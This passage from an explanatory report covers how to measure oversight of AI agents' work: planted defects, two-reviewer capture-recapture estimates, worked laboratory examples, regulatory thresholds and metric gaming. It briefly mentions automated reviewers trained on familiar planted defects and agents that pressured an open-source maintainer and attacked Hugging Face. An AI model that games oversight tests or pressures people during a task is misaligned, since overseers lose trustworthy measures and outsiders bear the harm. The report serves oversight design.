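|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human review | 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 20 days |
| Quick human approval | 5,000 | 40 | 8 | 45 days |
| AI review only | 3,000 | 12 | 4 | 30 days |

The defects suggest that most of the human reviews are less effective than an AI review, although 70% human coverage would look good if only the number of reviews were counted. If the defect rate after careful review rose from 2 to 4 per 1,000 while the reviews stayed the same, the work would probably have changed. For example, the code might have become faultier or more obscure, which would increase the demand for oversight.

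However, the company may have sent its simplest changes to the AI reviewer, which would make the AI look more capable than it is. It could correct for this by randomly choosing which of a set of similar, low-risk changes a person reviews. This would fairly test whether AI review can replace human review for that kind of work, without the company having to settle the question in principle first.

The retrospective shows problems late because someone has to find a defect before the company can count it. If 40 serious defects escape in January, staff might have found ten by the end of February and 30 by the end of July. A manager who compared January's ten with the 30 found so far from the previous summer's releases would wrongly conclude that fewer defects were escaping. The company can avoid this by comparing batches at the same age, for instance by counting only defects found within 60 days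 of release. Even then the figure arrives two months late, and the company may have switched to a new model by that time.

Defining a defect is also hard. People can usually agree that a program has a bug, but may disagree for years about whether an analysis is wrong. Many outputs are partly human-written, so the company has to track which parts came from AI. Chan and colleagues add that existing tests may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. In that case AI-generated work would appear to have fewer defects than it does.

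### Planting known defects

A company can get an earlier answer by planting defects and counting how many its reviewers find. Programmers in the 1970s called this *bebugging* and borrowed the idea from a radar system that used it to keep operators alert.

For example, if a company plants 40 serious defects over three months and reviewers find 30, the detection rate is 75%. If reviewers find 12 real serious defects in one week, the work they reviewed probably contained 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16, of which they missed four. This calculation works only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. The company also has to keep a list of the planted defects and remove any that reviewers miss, or the test will cause escaped defects.

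Reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing are not a reliable measure of oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on several tasks. Their confidence hardly varied across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and some misread the evidence they had. A log of their activity would still have looked like diligent review despite these failures.

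A detection rate therefore applies to one kind of work and one position in the process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the example of someone who approves an agent's overall plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one of its commands. Planting wrong values would be an unfair test of that person's oversight, but planting only bad plans would not show who catches the wrong values.

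The rate may also decline as supervisors lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". If so, a company that measured 75% in January cannot rely on that figure in December. Planting defects continuously would keep the figure current and might also keep reviewers sharper.

### Comparing two reviewers

Another method needs no planted defects. Two people review the same work separately, and the company compares what they found. Let *n1* and *n2* be the numbers of defects each reviewer found and *m* the number that both found. The estimated total is

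> total defects = n1 × n2 ÷ m

If Ana finds 20 defects and Ben finds 18, and 12 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30. Ben found 12 of Ana's 20 defects, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all defects, then 18 is 60% of the total, which is 30. Together they found 26 different defects (20 + 18 − 12), so about four remain undetected.

Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software researchers adopted the method in 1992.

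The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently, so that Ben is as likely to find a defect that Ana found as one she missed. If both use the same AI assistant and it points them to the same defects, they might have 15 in common instead of 12. The estimate then falls to 24, and since they have found 23 different defects, only one seems to remain. If they instead divide the work, so that Ana looks mainly for security holes and Ben for logical errors, they might have only six in common, and the estimate doubles to 60.

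Overlap also rises when some defects are easier to see, because two reviewers may find the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones, which the estimate then leaves out. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam conclude that software reviews do not fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates how many defects remain. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) found the same tendency in real inspections, and rather inaccurate estimates with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a model in which some defects are harder to find than others.

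The problem is likely to be worse for two AI reviewers built on the same model, since they may share most of their blind spots. A person and an AI system might be closer to independent. Planted defects can test whether two reviewers' misses are related. If each reviewer finds 60 of 100 planted defects and their misses are unrelated, they should miss about 16 of the same defects (40% of 40%). If they miss 30 of the same defects, they share blind spots, and the formula will underestimate the total.

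A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision if the true value is far enough from the threshold. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, consider a company that wants its inspections to find at least 57% of defects, the average in the literature they cite, and reinspects the work if they find fewer. Suppose an inspection finds 20 of 30 defects, or 67%. A model that underestimates the total by 20% gives 24 defects, which raises the estimated share found to 83%, and the work still passes, as it should. If the inspection had found only 15 of the 30, the estimated share would be 62.5%, and the work would pass when it should have failed.

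Their simulations covered 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty, with 1,000 inspections each. The best two-inspector method, Chapman's small-sample correction, led to better decisions overall than passing everything. This is compatible with Briand and colleagues' doubts about small teams, because a yes-or-no decision needs less precision than a count.

Companies may not know which defects both reviewers found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method that doesn't need this information, but it requires data from several items. Recording the overlap should give more precise results.

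### A hypothetical laboratory

The measurements can now be combined. If serious defects are spread evenly between reviewed and unreviewed work, and each faulty output has one,

> escaped serious defects = outputs × serious-defect rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

Laboratory A's agents produce 1,000 outputs a week, and 2% of them, or 20, have a serious defect. People review 80% of the outputs, which contain 16 of the defects, and catch 75% of those, or 12. Eight defects escape, four because reviewers missed them and four because nobody reviewed the outputs that contained them. Suppose a regulator allows ten escaped defects a week.

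| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a serious defect | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Review coverage | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Serious defects in reviewed outputs | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Serious defects caught | 12 | 8 | 13.5 |
| Serious defects that escape | 8 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Within the limit of ten? | Yes | No | Yes |

A and B have the same coverage, but B's reviewers find fewer defects and B exceeds the limit. C reviews half as much as the others but does best, because it has learned to select the risky outputs for review. A rule requiring 80% coverage would approve B and penalise C.

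Laboratory B could comply by adding an AI reviewer. If the AI checked everything and caught half of the defects that people let through, six would escape instead of 12. If it had nearly the same blind spots as the people and caught only a tenth, 10.8 would escape. The rule can treat human and automated review alike, as long as the company measures how many defects they catch together.

Growth can push a laboratory over the limit even if the quality of its review stays the same. If Laboratory A doubles its output and hires enough reviewers to keep both percentages unchanged, the number of serious defects that escape each week rises from eight to 16. It would have to halve its defect rate or improve its reviews to get back to eight.

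All these figures were calculated as if the detection rate were known exactly, but each laboratory estimated it from only 40 planted defects. Laboratory A found 30, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. It needs a rate of at least 62.5% to stay within the limit, so it may be over. Between 6.3 and 10.4 serious defects could be escaping each week. Laboratory B found 20, and its interval of 35% to 65% gives 9.6 to 14.4 escapes a week, so it may be under the limit.

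With 100 planted defects and the same detection rates, A's range would narrow to 6.8–9.5 and B's to 10.5–13.5, so neither range would include the limit.

The defect rate is uncertain too. If A's figure of 2% came from finding six serious defects in a thorough inspection of 300 outputs, the true rate could be from 0.9% to 4.3%. Even with a detection rate of exactly 75%, between 4 and 17 serious defects could go undetected. A laboratory in this position would learn more from inspecting further outputs than from planting further defects.

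### Turning the limit into a rule

A rule based on several metrics is harder to fool than one based on a single metric, and Chan and colleagues recommend combining their metrics because each has different weaknesses. But combining metrics carelessly causes new errors. If five unrelated metrics each give a false alarm in 5% of months, a rule that acts on any one of them will act wrongly in about 23% of months. If the rule instead requires all five to signal a problem, and each detects a real problem 80% of the time, it will catch only about a third of real problems.

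A sensible compromise is to use some metrics only to trigger a check, and to base restrictions only on the results of that check. If the load ratio were high or review comments fell sharply, a company would have to plant defects and inspect a sample of its work within, say, two weeks. Bodkin and colleagues likewise use measures of attention only to choose what to audit, and suggest later comparing those measures with the audit results. A company could compare its load ratio with escaped defects in the same way, to see at what level of overload the defects start to increase.

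Whoever sets the threshold must also choose whether to apply it to the average across teams or to the weakest team. If nine teams catch 90% of defects and one catches 10%, the average is 82%. That may be good enough if the weak team maintains a website, but if it maintains the monitors that watch every agent, its failures could undermine the other nine. The weakest result is a better basis for a rule when one team's failure affects everyone, but it requires more data. If ten teams each have a true detection rate of 75% and are each tested on only ten planted defects, there is a 56% chance that at least one will score 50% or lower by bad luck.

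Requiring a breach to last for some time reduces false alarms. Consider a sound laboratory that measures above the limit in 10% of weeks by chance, and an unsound one that does so in 80% of weeks. If each week's error is unrelated to the last, these are the chances that the rule acts in a given four-week period:

| Rule | Acts against the sound laboratory | Acts against the unsound laboratory |
|---|---|---|
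| One week above the limit | 34% | Over 99% |
| Three weeks out of four | 0.4% | 82% |
| Four weeks running | 0.01% | 41% |

The three-weeks-out-of-four rule looks best here, though Laboratory B would release 48 serious defects in those four weeks. Waiting makes sense for a steady flow of moderate harm but not for a sudden event like the attack on Hugging Face, so a single unauthorised break-in should be enough to trigger action.

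How cautious a rule should be depends on what its errors cost. It makes sense to act when

> chance of a breach > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed breach)

If the defect rate is 2%, and every detection rate seemed equally likely before the test, Laboratory A's 30 finds out of 40 leave about a 5.5% chance that it is over the limit. Whether a regulator should act on that chance depends on how much worse it considers a missed breach than a false alarm. If it considers a missed breach ten times as bad, it should act above 9%, and would leave A alone. At 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and the regulator would step in.

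A threshold also has to work better than passing all work. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that if passing everything is right 90% of the time, a rule that is also right 90% of the time only adds expense. People also have to follow the rule. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything, and a report from AT&T of software that was not reinspected even though the data indicated that it should be.

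Finally, the rule should specify when to relax restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in long chains of agent work. It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. A company that cuts approvals will collect less evidence of reliability, so it should keep inspecting a random sample of actions. It could also set the threshold for relaxing restrictions below the threshold for tightening them, for instance at seven escaped defects instead of ten, so that small fluctuations do not switch the restrictions on and off.

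### Metrics that become targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Software inspectors met this problem decades ago. Briand and colleagues describe a scheme that set lower and upper limits on the number of defects found per unit of work, because too few suggested a careless inspection and too many suggested that the work itself was bad. They warn that inspectors may be tempted to find just enough defects to pass, whatever the quality of the document.

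A limit on escaped defects, like a limit on time to detection, would reward companies that stop looking for defects. The rule should therefore set how much searching companies must do, such as how many outputs they inspect and how many defects they plant, and penalise those that skip it. If outsiders decided which defects are serious, companies could not relabel them as minor.

Planted defects become less useful as people learn what they look like. The risk is greater with automated reviewers because a developer can train them on old examples, perhaps without meaning to cheat. An outside tester could keep some new kinds of defect secret and use them once a year. If a reviewer finds 90% of the familiar kinds and 60% of the new ones, the 60% figure is the better guide to how it will handle mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

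Companies may also understate how much of their research they have automated. Chan and colleagues worry that fear of government intervention could lead them to do this, and suggest that outside organisations check or collect the figures. They also suggest that governments receive the most sensitive data in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would be enough to track a trend, but not to enforce a limit on one company.

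### How much risk is tolerable

Measuring how many serious defects escape doesn't establish how many should be allowed to, so the regulator has to justify its limit of ten a week. Suppose records show that one escaped serious defect in 500 leads to a major incident. A laboratory at the limit would let through 520 a year, which would lead to roughly one major incident a year.

Laboratory A could reduce its escapes from eight a week to five by reviewing the remaining 200 outputs equally well. At 30 minutes each, this would take 100 hours a week, or 5,200 a year, and would prevent about 0.3 incidents a year. Preventing one incident would therefore require nearly 17,000 hours of review.

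Up to this point, data can in principle settle any disagreement. Whether preventing an incident is worth 17,000 hours is a judgement that depends on the incident. Most people would probably think that too much to prevent a day's outage of a chatbot, and very little to prevent the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For harms like the theft, there may also be no records from which to estimate a figure like one in 500, so the judgement has to account for that uncertainty.

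A laboratory pays for its own reviewers and gains from releasing work sooner, but other people can bear the harm. Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer whom AISI's agents pressured had no say in how much risk they faced. This is a good reason for someone other than the laboratory to set the limit. The laboratory can still decide whether to meet it with more reviewers, better AI tools or fewer outputs, since it knows its own costs best. Whoever sets the limit should publish it before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be easy to justify a limit that every company already meets.
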